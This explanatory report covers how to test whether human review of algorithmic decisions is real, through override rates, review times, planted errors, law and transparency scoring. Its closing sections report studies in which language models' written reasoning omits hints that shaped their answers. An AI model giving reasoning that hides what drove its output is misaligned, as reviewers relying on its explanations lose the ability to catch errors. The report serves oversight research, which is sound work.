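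After the tool's launch in August 2016, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from the wrong history. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been, then compared reports with similar displayed scores but different correct scores. A worker who relied only on the displayed score would investigate these reports equally often, whatever their correct scores.

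| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on screen, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers were responding to something besides the score. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

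They were worse at catching scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers clearly corrected for these only in the highest band, and even there they investigated most of the reports the tool had flagged by mistake. A Maryland study cited in the paper found the reverse pattern in sentencing. When human error made a recommended sentence too long, judges tended to discount it, but they tended to go along with recommendations that were mistakenly short for violent offences. People may be quicker to correct the mistake they fear more, which for a hotline worker is probably leaving a child in danger.

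These corrective overrides don't prove that workers spotted the wrong scores. A worker who never looked at the displayed score would also investigate more of the reports whose correct score was high, since the call and the family's records would often suggest danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues can rule out that workers ignored the tool altogether. The share of reports investigated stayed at around 45% after the launch, but among reports that deserved the mandatory label it rose from 58% to 71%. In any one case, though, a worker may simply have formed a firm view from the call. The child benefits either way, but a manager can't tell from this result whether staff scrutinise the score.

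The "correct" score is also only what the tool would have calculated from the right data, and it still predicts a proxy outcome. One check by De-Arteaga and colleagues came closer to the family's real situation. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the rest. Selective labels limit this check too, because nobody visited the families whose reports the call workers turned down.

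Conditions in Allegheny helped workers catch the tool's mistakes. They could look up the true records in the county's data system while the tool was using false zeros, and those who had worked there before the launch had learned to judge reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well. Workers would also find it harder to notice an algorithm giving the wrong weight to accurate records, because looking up the records would not expose the mistake.

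### Overrides for reasons other than risk

Both studies score overrides against predicted or actual risk, but people sometimes override an algorithm without disagreeing about the risk. Suppose a judge will release one of two defendants. The first has a 20% risk of misconduct and is the only carer for two children, and the second has a 15% risk and lives alone. If the judge releases the first, the expected misconduct rate is 5 points higher than if the judge had released the second. Angelova and colleagues' method would count that as a lack of skill, even if the judge accepted the higher risk out of mercy.

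De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same issue about hotline workers. Workers consider risk alongside other factors, such as what the caller said, whether anyone has investigated the family recently, and whether the agency has staff to send. A worker can therefore trust the score completely and still have a good reason not to act on it.

A decision may also differ from a score that had no influence on it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range. A log that counts every departure from a mid-range score as an override would record caseworkers as disagreeing with scores they had disregarded.

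Another possible aim is fairness between racial groups, and the evidence on it is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up on the Allegheny fault, reports that racial and socioeconomic disparities were about the same after the tool's launch as before it, and substantially smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. So some decisions that look like mistakes when compared with the score also narrowed the gap between groups. This doesn't mean that workers intended that effect, or that the children in the reports they turned down were safe.

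In Kentucky, discretion had the opposite effect. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Albright found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after the state began using risk scores. Judges followed the scores more closely in whiter counties, and they overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Letting people override an algorithm can therefore widen racial gaps or narrow them, so an office has to measure which is happening.

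Some aims, such as re-election, are hard to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety, and some defendants were jailed because their hearings fell just before an election.

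### The bail researchers' reply

Angelova and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that bail judges in the city they studied may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, and that officials explicitly tell them so. By that standard, a judge who releases a riskier defendant out of mercy is making a mistake.

The researchers also tested whether judges' other possible aims could explain the result. Perhaps the weaker judges cared less about missed court dates and concentrated on preventing violence, in which case they should do well when only violent crime is counted. Or perhaps they were deliberately more lenient with some group, such as the young. They would then look unskilled overall, because they would release risky young defendants ahead of safer older ones. But a judge who assesses risk well should still match the algorithm among young defendants alone.

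| What the researchers counted | Judges doing worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| All misconduct, all defendants | 90% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% |
| New arrests only | 89% |
| New arrests for violent crime only | 94% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% |
| White defendants; non-white defendants | 92%; 80% |
| Aged 25 or under; 26 or over | 84%; 90% |
| Up to 12 years of schooling; more than 12 | 94%; 74% |
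| Felony charges; lesser charges | 78%; 81% |

The share never falls below 74%. These tests make it unlikely that the result comes from judges ranking types of misconduct differently, or from leniency towards any of these groups.

Angelova and colleagues also considered whether the weaker judges were giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of all the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants of equal risk. Judges with smaller gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group, and the claim that the best judges beat the algorithm on fairness as well as accuracy is based on this link. However, the link disappears in the appendix, which uses the size of each judge's difference from the algorithm instead of the two groups, so the claim about fairness is less certain than the one about accuracy. But even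 the absence of a link would count against the idea that the weaker judges were trading accuracy for equality.

The objection still holds where judges show mercy because of the details of a case. Nobody separately tested defendants who were a child's only carer or who would lose a job after a week in jail, so a judge who showed mercy for these reasons would look unskilled within every group in the table. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges have such aims, the results show that the judges fell short of their legal mandate, but not necessarily that they misjudged the risk.

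Their legal answer also applies only where the law sets a single aim. They note that judges passing sentence and colleges choosing students may weigh several aims at once, which makes the effect of discretion hard to judge. Child protection has the same difficulty. An agency could ask workers to record, with each override, whether they think the score is wrong or accept it but are acting on other grounds. It could check the first kind of override against later outcomes, where it has them, and ask experienced colleagues to review the second. Workers might learn to give whichever reason attracts less scrutiny, so the agency would need to review both kinds equally often.

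## Testing whether human review is real

An agency can learn nothing from the reasons workers record for their overrides about the recommendations they accept, which are usually the great majority. The person in the worked cases accepted 936 of 1,000 recommendations, and could have done so after studying every file or without opening any. To find out which, the agency can look at how long each review took. It can also insert recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

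### Review time

Most case software records when someone opens and closes a file, so review time is easy to collect. It is most useful for showing that a claimed review can't have happened. A reviewer who signs off 1,000 files in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 28.8 seconds for each, even without breaks. If the office has timed careful colleagues and found that nobody can read such a file in under five minutes, the reviewer can have read at most 96 of them.

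A longer review time proves much less. An experienced radiologist may need only seconds to see that a scan is normal, while a file left open over lunch can be mistaken for careful work. The freelancers in Almog's experiment slowed down when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, but their first answers were no more accurate. An office that sets a minimum time per file should expect some reviewers to leave files open until the time is up.

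Average review times can also hide cases that got almost no review. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. An AI tool rates job applicants green, amber or red, and a manager concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Suppose the manager spends five minutes on each of 20 green applicants and three seconds on each of 80 red ones. The average is just over a minute per applicant, which might pass for a quick but real review, although four in five applicants got three seconds. Reporting review times separately for each kind of recommendation would reveal the difference.

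### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurance offers a well-documented case of very short reviews. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna uses to check whether the procedure on a claim matches an approved diagnosis. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials by one doctor in January and February. Working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

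Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings.

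Patients sued in July 2023, and no court has yet established what happened. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case continue. As Courthouse News explains, a judge at that stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim. The judge dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their bills. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, when the two sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The plaintiffs planned to ask in late October for permission to sue on behalf of a wider group.

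PxDx compares codes with a list, so it is much simpler than current AI, but the same timing evidence would apply to anyone who signs off a machine's output. The 1.2-second figure, if accurate, rules out any reading of patient files, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica describes one denied blood test that an outside reviewer later found medically necessary, but a single case can't provide an error rate. Appeals wouldn't provide one either, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

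### Planting errors

An office can measure whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting wrong recommendations in their work. It takes past cases whose right answers it has checked independently, replaces the recommendation in some of them with a wrong one, and mixes all the cases into a reviewer's queue in random order. It then counts how many wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides. It also has to count overrides of right recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

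The office also needs to check the recommendations it assumes are right. Suppose a reviewer overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. The office scores this reviewer on 1,000 ordinary cases, assuming the AI was right in all of them, when it was wrong in 100. The reviewer overrides 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so the office records 105 needless overrides, a rate of 10.5%. That is more than double the true rate of 5%, and 60 of the 105 overrides were correct.

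In a guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends planting errors, a method it calls "forced error". In one of its examples, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. Scoring these steps separately makes sense, since a doctor may spot a bad dose and replace it with another bad one.

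AESIA wants the feature to work only in test environments, because an error planted in a live system could turn into a real one. Organisations would use it before launch and in training. Reviewers in a test environment, though, probably know they are being tested and check more carefully than they would at work. Planting errors in live work avoids this problem, but the software then has to intercept any error a reviewer accepts before anyone acts on it.

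Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, was a planted-error test. Each tester was given only one error, so they had no chance to learn what the planted errors looked like. But the 13.6% catch rate describes the group as a whole, and one result per person isn't enough to tell which testers were careful.

### Skill and willingness to override

A reviewer may catch more errors than a colleague just by overriding the AI more often. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates skill at spotting errors from a general willingness to override. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to human oversight in a 2024 paper on how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

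Overriding a wrong recommendation is called a hit, and overriding a right one is called a false alarm. The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who overrides it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some right ones arouse more than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong recommendations and the average for right ones, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

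d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The value of c is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to override and negative for those who are quick to do so.

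Suppose an office gives two reviewers the same 50 planted errors and 1,000 right recommendations.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False alarms | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Override rate | 80 / 1,050 = 7.6% | 190 / 1,050 = 18.1% |

Reviewers A and B are almost equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, but B needs less suspicion before overriding. A manager who looked only at the hits would therefore prefer B, and one who looked only at the override rates might suspect A of not paying attention. Reviewers with the same override rate can also differ in how well they spot wrong recommendations. The two invented reviewers who both overrode 6.4% of recommendations have sensitivities of about 1.0 and 2.9.

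The better threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, as in the worked example, Reviewer A gets 91.5% of decisions right and Reviewer B gets 84.5%, while the AI alone gets 90%. In every 1,000 cases, B catches 20 more errors than A but rejects 90 more correct recommendations. B is the better reviewer only if missing an error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation.

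With only 50 planted errors, each d′ in the table is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so an office shouldn't rank its reviewers on small differences. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations, which may not be true.

As a rough estimate, if Anthropic's testers rejected ordinary commands about as often as its users reject permission prompts in general (3%), their d′ as a group was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. That would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to refuse anything.

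Someone has to decide what counts as unfair before anyone can count how many unfair outputs a reviewer catches. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once. The same decisions could earn a reviewer a good score under one definition and a bad score under another.

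### When errors are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it best from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Boredom may contribute, but signal detection theory predicts the effect even for a perfectly attentive reviewer. If a share p of recommendations is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

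c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

As errors become rarer, the reviewer needs more suspicion before an override is likely to be right. For someone with a d′ of 1.9, like the two reviewers above, the best thresholds give these results:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught | Right recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 10% | 42% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.04% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. If a missed error were ten times as bad as a needless override, the reviewer in the bottom row would still catch only 40% of errors at the best threshold, up from 7%. Real reviewers don't calculate their thresholds, so the table shows the direction and possible size of the effect, not the results any particular office should expect.

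Reviewers may catch a much larger share of errors in a test where half the recommendations are wrong than they do at work. This gap grows as AI improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to find at work when the system is more accurate.

Planting errors in live work makes errors more common there as well. If an AI is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases, adding 50 planted errors raises the share of wrong recommendations to 5.7%. To plant 50 and keep the share at 1.5%, the office would have to spread them over nearly 10,000 ordinary cases, which is about a year's work for someone who reviews 40 a day. By then the system may have changed. If the office only wants to know how well reviewers do as a group, it can get an answer sooner by planting a few errors with each of many reviewers.

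In theory, d′ stays the same when only the reviewer's threshold for flagging an error moves, so it is better than the hit rate for comparing tests with different shares of errors. But if rare errors also make reviewers stop looking properly, d′ will fall too, and a test with many errors will overstate the d′ reviewers achieve when errors are rare.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A reviewer who catches 30 planted errors out of 30 may still miss nearly one in ten. Someone with a true miss rate of 9.5% has a 5% chance of catching all 30, because 0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the office would need 299 catches in a row. (A perfect score also makes d′ infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a hit and half a miss to the counts, and doing the same for false alarms.)

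Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Recycled files can have old dates or refer to a form that the office has stopped using, and reviewers can tell each other about these signs. Someone who has learned them will catch planted errors without becoming better at catching real ones. The office can update the details and vary the source of the files, then ask reviewers which cases they thought were tests. If they guess correctly more often than chance, the catch rate probably overstates how well they catch real errors.

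Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, even if nobody recognises them as planted. The simplest way to plant an error is to reverse the recommendation in a clear case, where anyone who reads the file will see that something is wrong. Real errors often occur in cases where the file misleads the person too. In the worked cases, the person caught 24 of the 60 AI errors where their own first answer was right, and none of the 40 where they had made the same mistake. A test built only from errors like the first 60 would give a catch rate of 40%, when the true rate across all 100 errors is 24%.

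Past mistakes uncovered by audits or appeals make better test material, although they leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed. The test should also include errors in both directions. The hotline workers in Allegheny County compensated for scores that were too low more reliably than for scores that were too high, so a test with only one kind would have been misleading.

### What the law asks for

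Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*, version as of 27 July 2026). A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

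The article contains no method for measuring whether oversight is effective. Its most concrete requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border, migration and asylum work. If each person misses 40% of false matches, as Reviewer A misses 40% of planted errors, and their mistakes are independent, 16% of false matches would get past both. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

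Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but the relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. AESIA's non-binding guide recommends analysing how people respond to forced errors, but it gives no number of errors to plant and no pass mark.

In the UK, whether a review is real decides which rules apply. If no human is meaningfully involved in a significant decision about someone, the law treats the decision as solely automated, and the organisation has to provide extra safeguards, such as a way to contest it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance, lists what the human should do or have:

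- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications
- take the relevant data and factors into account

The draft applies these criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement. An organisation can still use a sample to measure how well its reviewers work. Under the draft, organisations should also record how the human was involved, but it contains no measure of whether the involvement was adequate. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expects the final version later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

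The ICO's earlier advice came closer to naming a measure, in effect treating a low override rate as a warning sign. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit material, gives more detailed advice. It tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and set a sample size and target accuracy for human tests of the AI's output. It sets no equivalent accuracy target for the reviewers. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. This seems to test whether reviewers stand by their judgement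 under pressure, rather than whether they notice errors.

| Document | Status | Does it name a measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | In development in December 2025 | Not settled at that date |
| Spanish guide to human oversight | Not binding | Yes, responses to forced errors, with no pass mark |
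| UK draft guidance on automated decisions | Draft of March 2026 | No |
| UK audit material on human review | Guidance | Yes, logged overrides and the AI's accuracy, with no target for reviewers |

The ICO's findings on recruitment show why a measurement would help. Its staff spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' scores or answers. It concluded that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. The same process could include a real review of successful applicants but no review of rejected ones.

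The ICO doesn't report how many applicants this affected, and 30 employers can't represent the whole country. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but the employers in the recruitment study might well have said the same.

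### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that the overseer has received training on the system's limits, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode correctly.

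The case for checklists is mostly practical. They are quick, cheap and familiar to auditors, and a small company without a compliance department can follow them. Langer and colleagues worry that vague requirements could put such companies off using AI. A checklist can also reveal conditions that make a real review impossible, such as when a reviewer has no authority to override or has to clear 1,000 files a day.

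But an arrangement can meet every item on a checklist while the reviewer accepts every error. Langer and colleagues also point out that an auditor could keep adding items indefinitely, on skills, working hours or shift length. Without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

Experiments provide direct evidence of whether oversight works. They also let an organisation compare different screens, training courses or shift lengths and keep the one that helps most. But they take time and money, and need people who know how to design and interpret studies. A result from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office, or even to the same hospital after a software update or a change of staff. Experiments also cannot settle how many errors reviewers must catch for oversight to be good enough.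 A working group at the 2025 seminar on human oversight, whose report Langer and colleagues edited, concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement.

The compliance paper suggests combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. In the ICO's example, the hiring manager's training had covered the need to review every score, so an auditor would have ticked that item. It would be better to run an experiment when reviews of one kind of recommendation are implausibly short, or when the override rate is too low for the number of errors that an audit finds.

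The experiment can be small. An office with 30 reviewers could plant ten errors in each reviewer's cases over a year. If they caught 60% of the 300, the office would know its overall catch rate to within about six percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some reviewers were much better than others. Each person reviews 10,000 cases a year, so ten planted errors would hardly change how often they encounter an error.

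## What the system discloses and whether its explanations are faithful

A reviewer can catch a wrong recommendation only if something in the file or on the screen reveals the error. The AI system's transparency is supposed to help, but the word covers two kinds of information. One is about the system as a whole. For example, a benefits office may want to know how the developer tested its claims-checking tool and on what data. The other explains a single output, such as why the tool flagged the claim a caseworker is reviewing. A developer can provide one without the other, so they need different measures.

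### Counting what developers publish

Researchers measure disclosure by listing the items a developer could publish and counting how many it does publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many other AI products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

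| Part of the index | Indicators | Examples | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 34 | Sources of training data, energy use, organisation chart | 9.2 |
| The model itself | 30 | Results of capability tests, overlap between training and test data | 13.8 |
| Use of the model | 36 | Number of users, prohibited uses, reports of misuse | 17.8 |

Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements (a kappa of roughly 0.75) and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

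IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the scoring may explain part of that fall, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. OpenAI, for example, named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025.

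The scores also depend on who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could include information that outsiders would not have found. The scores are dated, since they cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025.

### What a high score leaves out

Wan and colleagues built the index to compare companies, and a high score doesn't necessarily help a caseworker. The index gives points for publishing information, so a developer that publishes poor test results gets the same point as one that publishes good ones. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does, as a company that rents its computers could do for energy use.

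Every indicator also counts equally. A company gets one point for an organisation chart of the teams that build its model, and one for measuring how far its test questions overlap with its training data. The overlap matters far more to anyone relying on the accuracy figures, because a model trained on the test questions will look more accurate than it is. None of the 13 companies disclosed the overlap, but all of them got the points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes.

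If only ten of the 100 items were useful to a caseworker, a developer that published the other 90 would score 90, and one that published only those ten would score 10. Companies with similar totals can also disclose different items. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, but their results differed on 18 indicators.

Many of the items are meant for other readers, such as investors, journalists and policymakers. An office could ask its own staff what they need. In the survey used in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith et al., 2026), people rank disclosures such as training data, audits and ways to report a wrong answer, then explain why they value the ones they rank highest. They can also reply that they would rather have just the answer.

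Disclosures about a foundation model, however useful, may not cover the product a caseworker uses. The supplier may have added its own instructions and data, and the model's developer can't know how accurate that product is on one office's claims.

### Levels for different readers

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, treats different groups of readers separately. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that IEEE later ratified it. The standard covers software as well as robots, and *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024) mentions chatbots for medical diagnosis among the systems covered.

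The draft defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For robots, two of the scales look like this in shortened form:

| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and actions |
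| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | (Not defined) | Tools for visualising the log |

An assessor reports a level for each group instead of a single total score, so an office can look up the level for the group its staff belong to. In an invented example from Winfield and colleagues, a talking teddy bear reaches level 2 for investigators but only level 1 for the general public. An office learns almost nothing from being told only that a system complies, because compliance requires just level 1 for one group, which a tool could reach with a manual alone.

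Level 3 for users requires an explanation of a single action. In 2021 most robots could not provide one, but a language model will now answer any "why" question fluently. The draft's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the action, but an assessor awards a level by deciding only whether the feature is present. The scale includes no procedure for checking whether the explanations are true.

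### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act concerns what developers of high-risk systems must tell the organisations that use them, which the law calls deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, in the version of 27 July 2026, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions that cover, among other things:

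- its purpose, its tested accuracy, and circumstances that could reduce that accuracy
- known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- how well it performs for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- any features that help to explain its output, where applicable
- the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires
- how to collect and interpret its logs, where relevant

Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* notes.

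The list fits a caseworker's needs much better than most of the index does. Knowing that a tool is less accurate for self-employed claimants, for example, would help a caseworker decide which recommendations to doubt. But the instructions go to the deployer, so an agency could have complete instructions that its caseworkers have never read. The words "where applicable" also mean that the instructions don't have to describe explanations if the system gives none. For systems that do explain their output, the article includes no test of whether the explanations are faithful.

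### Testing an explanation

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. A faithful explanation can still give a bad reason. If a tool flagged a claim because of the claimant's postcode, a faithful explanation would name the postcode, giving the caseworker grounds to override the tool. An unfaithful one might cite late paperwork, and the caseworker would have no reason to object.

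A simple, invented tool shows how researchers test whether an explanation is faithful. The tool gives every benefits claim 20 points, then adds 30 if the claimant returned forms late, 25 if they moved house in the past year and 5 if they have part-time earnings. It flags any claim with 50 points or more. A claim with all three factors gets 80 points, so the tool flags it. One explanation attributes the flag to the late forms and the house move, and another attributes it to the part-time earnings.

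In a removal test, the researcher deletes the facts that an explanation names, runs the tool again and sees how much the output changes. In the reverse test, the researcher keeps only the named facts.

| | Late forms and house move | Part-time earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 80, flagged | 80, flagged |
| Named facts deleted | 25, not flagged | 75, flagged |
| Only the named facts kept | 75, flagged | 25, not flagged |

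The first explanation passes both tests and the second fails both. But deleting facts one at a time can mislead a researcher who looks only at the recommendation. The claim still gets 50 points without the late forms and 55 without the house move, so the tool flags it either way, and the researcher would conclude that neither fact mattered. The researcher can avoid this mistake by also looking at the score and deleting facts in combination.

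A randomisation test checks the method that generates the explanations. The researcher scrambles what the model has learned and asks for a new explanation of the same case. Here, the researcher could swap two of the weights, so that part-time earnings add 30 points and late forms add 5. A reliable method should now list the earnings first. If it still lists the late forms first, it may be selecting whatever seems suspicious, regardless of the model's weights. A method that highlights the same parts of an X-ray after scrambling may be tracing the outlines of bones. A method that passes the test could still be wrong, since random highlights would also change.

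The hint test suits language models that write out their reasoning before they answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). Suppose the office replaces its simple tool with such a model and runs 1,000 old claims through it twice, the second time with a note in each file saying that the team leader suspects fraud. The model switches from passing to flagging 200 claims, and its reasoning mentions the note in 60 of them, a disclosure rate of 30%. However, language models can give different answers to the same input. If 20 of those claims would have changed without the note, the note caused only about 180 changes, and the rate is nearer 33%.

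Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study that cut short, paraphrased or added mistakes to the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models. If adding a serious mistake to a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

### Deleting facts creates strange cases

A removal test can mislead because the edited case may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A benefits claim with no income field, or an X-ray with a grey square over one lung, could change the output just because it is unusual. The explanation would then appear faithful because of a change that had nothing to do with the deleted facts.

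One remedy is to compare the result with the effect of random deletions. Suppose deleting the two facts that an explanation names lowers a score by 55 points, but deleting two random facts lowers it by 20 on average. The oddness of an incomplete file could account for about 20 of the 55 points, and the other 35 are better evidence that the named facts mattered.

Researchers can also fill the gap with values from other real claims and average the results, although this can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Or they can retrain the model without the deleted facts, so that files lacking them match its training data. But the retrained model may learn to rely on other facts, and it isn't the model whose output the explanation described. Training the original model on some incomplete files from the start avoids both problems, but only its developer can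 do that.

### What language models leave out

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, though a caseworker could easily assume that it does. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a 2023 hint test by Turpin and colleagues, in which models used their reasoning to justify answers they had taken from superficial cues in the question.

Newer models trained to reason at length do better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put cues into exam questions and looked at cases where a cue had influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

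Later in 2025, Anthropic published less encouraging results in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged over several types of hint. *Lie to Me* cites another study, in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints in 94.6% of cases and helpful ones in fewer than 2%.

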